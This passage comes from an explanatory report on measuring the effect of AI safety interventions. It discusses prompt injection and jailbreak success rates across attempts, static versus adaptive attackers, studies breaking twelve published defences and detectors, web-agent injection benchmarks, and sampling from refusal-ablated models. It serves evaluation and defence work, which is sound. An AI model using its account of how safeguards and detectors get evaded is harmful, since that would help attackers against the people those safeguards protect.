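Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of the harm judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its mistakes are random, it will report a success on 0.1% of targets after one attempt and 63% after 1,000, even if the model never produces harm. This may partly explain why the two judges disagreed. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. Evaluators should therefore recheck the successes, particularly on targets with only one success.

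### Results from Anthropic's models

Anthropic publishes the success rates of prompt injection attacks for several numbers of attempts in its system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Each attack targets a scenario, which is a task with a harmful action that the attacker wants the model to take.

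According to Anthropic, one test of Claude Opus 4.5 used attacks that the security company Gray Swan had collected from expert human testers, keeping those that had worked on several models. The Decoder, in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, reported success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The measured rate is close to this at ten and far below it at 100, as one would expect if some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

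A Beta distribution does not fit these figures perfectly. One with a mean of 4.7% that reaches 63% at 100 attempts would give about 28% at ten, less than the 33.6% reported. The figures may also need revising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company and Gray Swan later corrected grading errors. With the new grading, and counting only attacks hidden in outside material, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 16.5% at 100 attempts. The narrower range of attacks probably accounts for some of the difference from the earlier figure.

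Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, with and without additional safeguards that detect injected instructions. The attacker was a program from Gray Swan that could refine its attack over 200 attempts. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons in writing before it acts, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 17.8% to 9.7% after one attempt and from 78.6% to 57.1% after 200. These are relative reductions of 46% and 27%.

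The percentages at 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the improvement there may come from only three scenarios. In an earlier test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.5 card, the one-attempt rate fell from 14.2% to 9.1% with safeguards, but the rate at 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. That rise is equivalent to one more scenario out of 14 and could easily be chance.

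In one test, attack success rates at one attempt and at 15 attempts fell by about the same proportion between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic ran both models against 1,130 attacks in a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios. The success rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2% at one attempt and from 5.5% to 2.0% at 15, reductions of 60% and 64%. The 60% figure is imprecise because the rates are rounded. The formula also predicts some agreement here. If k × p is small for every target, few targets fail more than once in k attempts, so the rate at k is close to k times the average of p, however much p varies between targets. We can therefore infer little from these results about the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

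Anthropic's other tests of Opus 5 allowed up to 200 attempts per scenario, and in these tests the two kinds of figure often changed by different amounts. Some of the tests measured the effect of probes, a safeguard that inspects incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. All the results in the table are with extended thinking.

| Change | Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
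|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 7.03% to 0.56% | 23 to 13 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Graphical interface | 200 | 7.14% to 0.54% | 7 to 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Web browser | 10 | 31.5% to 3.70% | 81 to 11 of 129 |
| Probes added to Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.56% to 0.18% | 13 to 4 of 40 |
| Probes added to Opus 5 | Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% to 0.25% | 1 to 1 of 14 |
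| Probes added to Mythos 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.45% to 0.41% | 8 to 11 of 40 |

In the coding tests, the share of successful attempts was 92% lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8, but the number of scenarios with at least one success was only 43% lower. A scenario counts the same in the second figure whether a few or most of its 200 attempts succeed. In the web browser tests, where each scenario had only ten attempts, the two figures fell by nearly the same amount, 88% and 86%.

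The graphical interface provides the clearest example of concentrated risk. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in a single scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If the rate had been uniform across the 14 scenarios, about nine of them would have had at least one success. Adding probes roughly halved the successes to seven, again in one scenario. At seven successes in 200 attempts, an attacker with another 200 attempts in that scenario would still almost certainly succeed, so the probes halved the average rate but made practically no difference to the chance of at least one success.

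With Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, probes slightly lowered the share of successful attempts in coding, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from eight to eleven. This can happen because successes that spread over more scenarios raise the rate at k even if their total falls. But the totals are only about 36 and 33 successes out of 8,000 attempts, so chance alone could produce the rise.

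The rows with probes isolate the effect of a safety intervention because the model stays the same, whereas Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ in many other ways. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is fixed. None of these tests quite meets that assumption, and those where the attacker redesigns the attack after a failure are the furthest from it.

Anthropic considers the tests with 200 attempts deliberately generous to the attacker, who could prepare on the same scenarios used in the test. In practice, an attacker usually doesn't know the details of the system, and each further attempt raises the chance of detection. For a developer who can block an account after 20 suspicious requests, the rate at 20 attempts is more useful than the rate at 200, unless the attacker can open another account.

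## What happens to the effect when attackers adapt to the intervention?

When an intervention stops an attack from working, attackers look for a new one, so the model receives different inputs than it did before. An evaluator can measure the intervention's effect with the attacks held fixed or let attackers adapt, and the two results can be very different.

The static effect uses a static attack set, a list of attacks fixed before the test. The adaptive effect uses an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the intervention. Write r₀(a) for the success rate of attack a against the old system and r₁(a) for its success rate against the new one. Then:

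Static effect = average of r₁(a) over the fixed set − average of r₀(a) over the same set

Adaptive effect at budget B = r₁(best attack found against the new system) − r₀(best attack found against the old system)

The attack budget B is the queries, compute or human time the attacker may use, and it must be the same for both searches. The static effect is an average over a list of attacks, while the adaptive effect estimates the worst case over all attacks available to the attacker.

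Suppose a test set contains three known attacks, and a fourth exists that nobody has put in a test set.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, in the set | 80% | 2% |
| 2, in the set | 70% | 3% |
| 3, in the set | 60% | 1% |
| 4, not in the set | 60% | 60% |

The average over the set falls from 70% to 2%, so the static effect is −68 percentage points. If an attacker has enough time to try all four attacks, they switch from attack 1 to attack 4, and the adaptive effect is only −20 points.

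A static test can also understate an effect. If its attacks rarely worked before the intervention, their success rate has little room to fall. Anthropic stopped reporting one of Gray Swan's benchmarks because several Anthropic models in a row had scored at or near the maximum.

### Attacks chosen because they worked

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on published attack prompts. These prompts were usually published because they worked on an earlier model, so testing on them makes almost any later system look safer.

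Part of the bias is regression to the mean. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks once each on a model, and every attack has a 10% chance of success. If they keep the 100 or so that worked and run them again on the same model, about ten will work. A developer who compares the first run with the second would report a 90-point fall in the success rate without having changed anything. Resampling on the old system, as described earlier for prompts, removes this error.

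Testing the old and new systems on the same fixed set of attacks doesn't remove the bias from attacks that suit one particular model. Suppose the two systems are equally weak: 10% of all possible attacks always work on each, and 40% of the attacks that work on one also work on the other. If testers collect the set by finding attacks that work on the old system, the success rate falls from 100% on the old system to 40% on the new one, a static effect of −60 points. If they collect it from the new system instead, the rate rises from 40% to 100%, a static effect of +60 points. The adaptive effect is zero, because an attacker can find a working attack equally easily on either system.

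Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked safer than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in a browser-use test but less safe in the coding test, which fits this pattern. For the browser-use test, professional testers searched for attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the same attacks on other models. Without safeguards, 40.0% of attempts succeeded on Opus 4.7 and 31.5% on Opus 4.8. In the coding test, the attacking program had trained on Opus 4.6 and other older models, and the rates were 2.34% for Opus 4.7 and 7.03% for Opus 4.8.

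Anthropic also held a one-week competition in which testers attacked the models directly without knowing which was which. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 was presumably weaker than Opus 4.7 again, since Sonnet 4.6 had the highest per-attempt attack success rates of the three in the other tests. The way attacks were selected could explain why the browser test favoured Opus 4.8, because, as Anthropic notes, attacks found against Opus 4.7 may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. However, Opus 4.8 may really be better in a browser.

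Evaluators can reduce the bias by keeping only attacks that worked on several models, as Gray Swan does for its benchmarks. But a model that testers targeted while collecting the attacks is still at a disadvantage. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic marks the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because testers had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks.

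### Why the best attack found is only a lower bound

Nobody can try every possible attack, so the best attack found is at most as strong as the best one that exists. Write g₀ for the gap between the two on the old system and g₁ for the gap on the new one. Then:

measured adaptive effect = true effect − (g₁ − g₀).

If both searches fall short by the same amount, the errors cancel. If the search against the new system falls short by more (g₁ > g₀), the evaluator measures an improvement that isn't real.

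Suppose that one attack in 1,000 works on each system, and that an attacker tries attacks at random. With 5,000 tries, the attacker has a 99.3% chance of finding one that works, but with 100 tries the chance is only 9.5%. An evaluator who allowed 5,000 tries on the old system and 100 on the new one would measure a fall of about 90 percentage points in the attack success rate, even though the systems are equally weak. This imbalance can easily arise, because the old system may have had years of attacks from the public while the new one has had a few weeks of testing by its developers.

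Anthropic's coding tests show how much the results depend on the attacker. In February 2026, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's standard attacking program could not find a successful attack on Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger one. With 200 attempts per scenario, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 57.5% of scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 60.0% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns readers not to compare these results with those in earlier system cards. Such a comparison would make the newer models look far less safe than Opus 4.6, even though the attacker had changed too.

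The stronger attacker still found no successful attacks against Claude Mythos Preview with extended thinking. That model may be robust, or an attacker trained against it might succeed. The same doubt applies to the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in the previous section's coding results, because the attacker trained on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

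In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a study of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. The study's four methods of searching for attacks were following the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. The table gives their results from automated search.

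| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
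| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Test hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and fixed attacks against MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time.

The table gives only success rates after the intervention. To calculate an adaptive effect, an evaluator would also need the success rate of the best attack on each undefended system. The figures still cap the effect, because no success rate exceeds 100%. If attackers reach 96% against MetaSecAlign, the defence can have lowered the highest achievable success rate by at most 4 percentage points. For PIGuard, the most resistant defence in the table, the limit is 29 points. A better search against the defended system could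 only lower these limits.

Automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of scenarios and defences that the human participants also attacked, and the participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favoured the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, and hundreds of people can try many more ideas than a single automated search. Still, a developer who had relied on automated search would have put the maximum success rate on those scenarios at 69% when it was really 100%.

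Nasr and colleagues don't measure how much harder the defences made the attacks. They assume an attacker with ample computing power and aim to find out whether a defence works. In their view, a defence that can be broken by running a cluster of processors for a day shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense.

The number of queries an attack takes can matter to a developer. Suppose an intervention reduces the success rate of random attacks from one in 100 to one in 10,000. An attacker with 100 queries then succeeds 1% of the time instead of 63%. With 100,000 queries, the attacker is almost certain to succeed in either case. The adaptive effect is −62 percentage points with 100 queries and practically zero with 100,000, so reports of it should always state the query budget.

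An adaptive attack that searches for outputs the harm judge scores highly will sometimes find ones that fool the judge without being harmful, which inflates the measured success rate. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule this out. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures don't rank the defences reliably.

### One attack with many settings

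Even a published attack is rarely a single fixed thing. It usually has settings, such as the template it uses or the number of rounds of revision, and an attacker whose first choice fails can change them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to report alongside the success rate of the best setting:

Variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

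Union coverage = share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeds

Variant sensitivity is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage accounts for the possibility that different settings succeed on different prompts.

Researchers ran two attacks on 100 harmful prompts, using small open models. The first attack had nine settings (three templates, each with one, two or three rounds), and the second had 36.

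| Attack | Model | Best setting | Mean of settings | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 settings | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| 9 settings | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| 36 settings | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| 36 settings | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| 36 settings | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

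A developer who fixes only the best-known setting may gain much less than the static effect suggests. On Mistral-7B, the best of the nine settings succeeded on 69% of prompts. If an intervention blocked that setting completely and left the others unchanged, a test of that setting alone would show a 69-point drop. But union coverage could fall by at most 33 points, from 88% to 55%, because another template succeeded on 55% of prompts after three rounds.

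Maple and colleagues argue that an attacker can use several settings and so reach more prompts than any single setting does. They are replying to the objection that the best setting is the right one to report because it represents what an attacker can do. They agree that the figure for the best setting is useful. They expect little extra work from including several settings, since researchers usually run many before choosing one to report.

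Union coverage can overstate the benefit of varying the settings. Trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts, and some of the extra successes may come from repetition alone. If the best setting had an 81% chance of success on every prompt, three tries with it would give a 99% chance of at least one success. To measure what the variety of settings adds, an evaluator could compare one try at each of the 36 settings with 36 tries at the best one.

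Variant sensitivity is hard to use for measuring an intervention's effect. Suppose an intervention leaves the success rate of the attack's best setting at 80% but lowers the mean across settings from 40% to 8%. Variant sensitivity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the model is safer on most settings. It also rises if a researcher adds settings that don't work to the list. It is more useful for judging whether a published success rate is typical of an attack than for deciding whether a defence works.

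### What a beatable defence can still achieve

Many people who misuse a model will not search for new attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated attackers, and they describe detectors as useful but limited.

The benefit depends on who is attacking. Suppose that 95% of harmful attempts copy known jailbreaks, which succeed 40% of the time, and that the other 5% come from skilled attackers, who succeed 90% of the time. A filter lowers the success rate of known jailbreaks to 1% but doesn't affect skilled attackers. The overall success rate falls from 42.5% to about 5.5%, a reduction of 87%. The benefit is large if each success does a similar amount of damage, but small if skilled attackers cause most of the damage, or if one of them publishes a method that gets past the filter and everyone else copies it.

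A form of adversarial training has also held up better than the ones in the table above. Those defences learned from a limited stock of attacks, and similar training had already failed in image recognition. Robust optimisation, by contrast, searches for a new attack on the current model throughout training. It minimises

E[max over attacks a of L(x, a)],

where L(x, a) is the model's loss on input x under attack a, and the mean is over inputs. Ordinary training on attacks minimises an average over attacks instead. Nasr and colleagues write that only this kind of adversarial training has given image models meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack covered by the search.

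Robust optimisation is difficult to transfer to language, because searching for attacks on text is slow and unreliable. One well-known automated attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. The method would have to run a search throughout training, so a developer would need one that uses much less compute. Such a search may find only weak attacks, and the model would then become robust only to those.

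Researchers have tested Constitutional Classifiers, the Anthropic filters described in the first section, against both static and adaptive attacks. The filters cut the success rate of Sharma and colleagues' fixed collection of jailbreaks by more than 80 percentage points. Human testers who later attacked Cunningham and colleagues' version of the filters found only about one serious weakness per 53,000 queries.

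The filters could therefore be beaten, but only with a great deal of work. Measuring their effect against adaptive attackers would require the same testers to attack the unguarded model with the same number of queries. They would presumably have needed very few, since that model seldom refused even the fixed jailbreaks. The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, should be harder to evade because it checks each reply alongside its prompt, and a reply that looks harmless by itself can still answer a harmful request. Its low flag rate on production traffic is evidence that it seldom disrupts ordinary users, but does not show how well it resists attackers.

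Anthropic also tested its browser extension with and without safeguards, using an automated adaptive attacker with a fixed budget of 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reports that, with Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks that the model encountered succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For three other models, the improved safeguards lowered the rate from about 11% to about 2%. These results are much better than those in Nasr and colleagues' table. However, Anthropic says the attacker tries and combines techniques already known to work, which is a narrower search than inventing new attacks. The rates are also averages over attempts, not the success rate of the best attack.

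### Browser tests in 129 environments

The browser attacks found against Opus 4.7 cover 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. All results below use extended thinking. The May 2026 safeguards are those described in the Opus 4.8 card. Auto mode, described in the Opus 5 card, combines the probes from the previous section with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Model | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Environments with at least one success |
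|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 40.0% | 78.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | None | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | Auto mode | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.70% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0% |

Auto mode is a large part of the reason for the zero in the last row, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took as a sign that a major security problem might be over. No attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 with auto mode either, although 29.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards.

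The result is also closer to a static effect than an adaptive one. Opus 4.8 without safeguards has the same rates in both cards, so Anthropic probably used the same attacks for Opus 5. If so, the testers had developed them against a model two versions older, and nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or auto mode. The fall from 62.8% of environments to 8.5% may partly reflect how well the attacks suited the older models. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a competition in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

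Other companies' figures are even harder to interpret. According to a VentureBeat comparison of four developers, OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, down from 0.998 for an earlier model, but the test used only known attacks on one type of product. Meta reported that two safeguards together cut attack success on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. That is a static effect, and one of the safeguards belongs to the PromptGuard family, whose detector Nasr and colleagues bypassed more than 90% of the time.

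### Independent tests in 2026

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on agents that use websites. The researchers built mock versions of ten sites and tried to get an agent to enter login details, grant a permission or download a file. Their attacker was a language model that knew how each defence worked and could revise a page for up to ten rounds. They then tested the chosen page in three fresh runs, so that lucky successes during the search would not inflate the result.

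The table covers the defences that had been best at stopping fixed attacks. Both types of agent see the screen, and one also reads the page's code.

| Defence | Agent | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Screen and code | 89.3% | Not tested |
| SnapGuard | Screen and code | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | Screen and code | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| None | Screen only | 92.0% | Not tested |
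| SnapGuard | Screen only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Screen only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screen only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard has a static effect of −73 points for the agent that reads screen and code. Nearly all its alarms came from a check that responded to the plain layout of the test pages, which an attacker can change. The adaptive effect is uncertain because the researchers did not search for better attacks on the undefended agent. Such a search would presumably have reached an attack success rate between 89.3% and 100%, which puts the measured adaptive effect between about −9 and −19 points. SnapGuard therefore still seems to have helped, but much less than in the static test.

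DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, had a smaller effect against static attacks on the agent that reads the code, but it lost little of that effect when the attacker adapted. This may be because the attacker could change how a page looked but not the action the page was meant to trigger. With the same agent, DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

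Zhang and colleagues then trained another detector on their own attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 87.0% to zero for one agent and from 91.5% to zero for the other. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% and 38.9%, so the detector had mostly learned to flag pop-ups, whether or not they were harmful. The attacks were also not adapted to the new detector, and they used the kind of page it had been trained on. The study used small open models as both the agents and the attacker, so a stronger attacker might do better against all of these defences.

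*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a larger test, with 7,826 harmful requests, on three more capable models from Anthropic. It counted a reply as harmful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, this panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes flagged by the model that had guided the search for attacks.

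Fixed templates that disguise a request succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Each request went through six templates, so the templates succeeded on at most 1.0% and 0.2% of requests. An adaptive search, in which another language model revised its prompts after seeing the replies, succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests. Part of the search's advantage comes from using more queries per request than a single template does. But most of its successes came within one or two revisions, which suggests that the feedback helped.

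Fable 5 gave 79% fewer harmful replies than Opus 4.8 to the fixed templates but only 41% fewer under adaptive search. Most of the 41% difference arose because Fable 5 replied less often. It responded to 56.1% of the search attempts, while Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0%. When the models did reply, the attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Declining to reply still protects against attacks, so Fable 5's lower overall rate is a benefit, provided that it doesn't decline harmless requests as often.

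Franco later tested a newer model, Fable 5.1. The two types of attack that all three models faced succeeded 8.19% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5. This threefold increase may mean that Fable 5.1 is weaker, or that it faced a better attacker, because Franco had switched to a newer attacking model between the two rounds and changed the model that guided the search. Only a new test of Fable 5 with the newer attacker could separate the two explanations.

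## How can a change in rare harms be measured with a feasible number of tests?

The most direct way to measure a rate of harm is to sample many replies and count the harmful ones. When harm is rare, this takes more replies than most evaluators can collect, and measuring a change in the rate takes even more. Several newer methods need fewer replies, but they depend on assumptions that an intervention can make false.

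### The cost of counting

Suppose an evaluator samples n replies and finds no harmful ones. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Even if a model gives 10,000 harmless replies in a test, its true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful replies in such a test. Finding none after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the intervention did anything.

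To show that a rate has fallen, an evaluator has to sample enough replies from both versions. The usual formula is:

replies per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

Here p₀ and p₁ are the rates before and after the intervention. The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the formula gives

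7.85 × 0.00015 / 0.00005² ≈ 471,000 replies per version.

Among those replies, the evaluator should expect only about 47 harmful ones before the intervention and 24 after it. Detecting a halving from 10% to 5% takes only about 430 replies per version. Larger improvements take fewer replies to detect, but a tenfold fall from 1 in 10,000 still takes about 107,000 per version.

Testing both versions of the model on the same prompts helps a lot only if a few prompts cause most of the harm. If every prompt carries the same tiny risk, the two versions almost never fail on the same prompt, so pairing removes almost no noise. But if one prompt in 10,000 always produces harm without the intervention, and the intervention fixes half of those prompts, about 157,000 prompts are enough to detect the change.

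### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling is an old statistical technique for estimating the probability of rare events. Angell and colleagues apply it to language models by drawing replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which they call the proposal model. Harmful replies are common there, and the evaluator corrects for this by giving each one a weight:

weight = probability of the reply under the real model / probability of the reply under the proposal model

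estimated harm probability = total weight of the harmful replies / number of replies sampled

The evaluator can calculate both probabilities exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every token and a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A reply that the proposal model gives 1,000 times as often as the real model counts for a thousandth as much in the estimate. This correction makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true harm probability, as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful reply that the real model can.

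The spread of estimates around that average depends on the proposal model. Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 samples, and the proposal model gives the same harmful replies, in the same proportions, half the time. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. With 500 samples from the proposal model, the standard error is about 4.5% of the true value. Sampling the real model directly would take about 5 million replies to reach the same precision.

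A poor proposal model can mislead an evaluator without any visible sign. Suppose half of the real model's harmful replies are of a second kind, which the proposal model gives only once in 100,000 samples. In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate jumps to about 100 times the true value. The average across many tests is still correct, but almost every evaluator who runs the test once will report about half the real risk.

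Angell and colleagues make their proposal models by activation steering, partly removing the activation direction that controls whether the model refuses. Removing more of it makes harmful replies more common but less like the real model's, so the importance weights vary more.

Two adjustments keep the models close. The first blends the token probabilities of the unsafe model with those of the real model. The second switches to the real model after a certain number of tokens. From then on, the two probabilities are equal, so the weight stops changing. The researchers chose the settings using a tenth of the prompts, then applied them to every prompt.

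They tested the method on the 313 harmful requests described in the first section. For most requests, an estimate from 1,000 weighted replies agreed with one from 10,000 plain replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. They also tested two models on questions that invite flattery or made-up facts. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, which was rarer than made-up facts.

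If the same saving applied to a before-and-after comparison, it would need between 24,000 and 47,000 replies per version instead of 471,000. But nobody has checked the method far below 1 in 10,000, because the plain samples used as a benchmark are imprecise there. Even ten harmful replies out of 10,000 are compatible with any true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful reply. Some of their estimates are much smaller than anything they could verify, including one of 5 in a trillion.

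### Rankings and rewordings

Angell and colleagues found that a small test may give the wrong safety ranking, so it might not be a good substitute for a large sample. The table gives the share of the 313 requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
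| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on the greedy test. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. The ranking of two versions of one model could reverse in the same way.

Because these estimates need fewer tests, the researchers could also use the 25 paraphrases per request from the first section to measure how wording affects the probability of harm. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the worst rewording raised that probability for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700.

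To check that the high estimates for the worst rewordings were not just due to chance, the researchers drew 100 ordinary replies to each of 100 requests, both in the original wording and in the worst rewording. With the worst rewording, the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

An evaluator who tests an intervention on one wording per request may measure how the risk changed for that wording but miss how it changed for others. Testing the model with and without the intervention on the same list of rewordings would avoid this, but would require many more prompts.

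Harm probabilities for a sample of prompts can also be used to predict the risk on new ones. If a share F of prompts have a harm probability at or below some threshold, then

chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold = 1 − F^n.

If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, for example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed it is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the risk on the remaining 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the split was random and both parts presumably contained rewordings of the same requests. The formula also predicts zero risk for any threshold that no test prompt exceeded, even if new prompts could exceed it, because the estimate of F is then 1.

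### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

Jones and colleagues try to predict risks higher than any observed in the test. They use a small sample of prompts to estimate the highest harm probability among a much larger number of prompts, whereas SABER, described earlier, extrapolates to a larger number of attempts on each target.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem states that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each harm probability p to a score:

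score = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 90% has a score of 2.25. The score has no upper limit, so an evaluator can extend a straight line through the scores without predicting a probability above 1.

If the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, the share of prompts above a high score s falls roughly exponentially as s rises. Its logarithm is then close to a straight line:

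log(share of prompts with a score above s) = a × s + b, where a is negative.

The evaluator fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the highest score should be near the level that a share 1/n of prompts exceeds. Setting the left side to log(1/n), which is −log n, and solving for s gives

forecast of the highest score among n prompts = −(log n + b)/a.

The last step converts the score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−score)).

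Suppose a test gives a = −4 and b = −14.64. The forecast of the highest harm probability is then 0.1% among 1,000 prompts and 11% among 100,000. Without extrapolating from the slope of the tail, a developer who saw nothing above 0.1% in a test of 1,000 prompts would have little reason to expect a prompt that produces harm about one time in nine.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared each forecast with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

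Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the broader range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000.

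The method underestimated the true maximum 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, did so 72% of the time. An overestimate is the less dangerous error when a developer is deciding whether one model is safe enough, but overestimating the harm before an intervention exaggerates the intervention's benefit.

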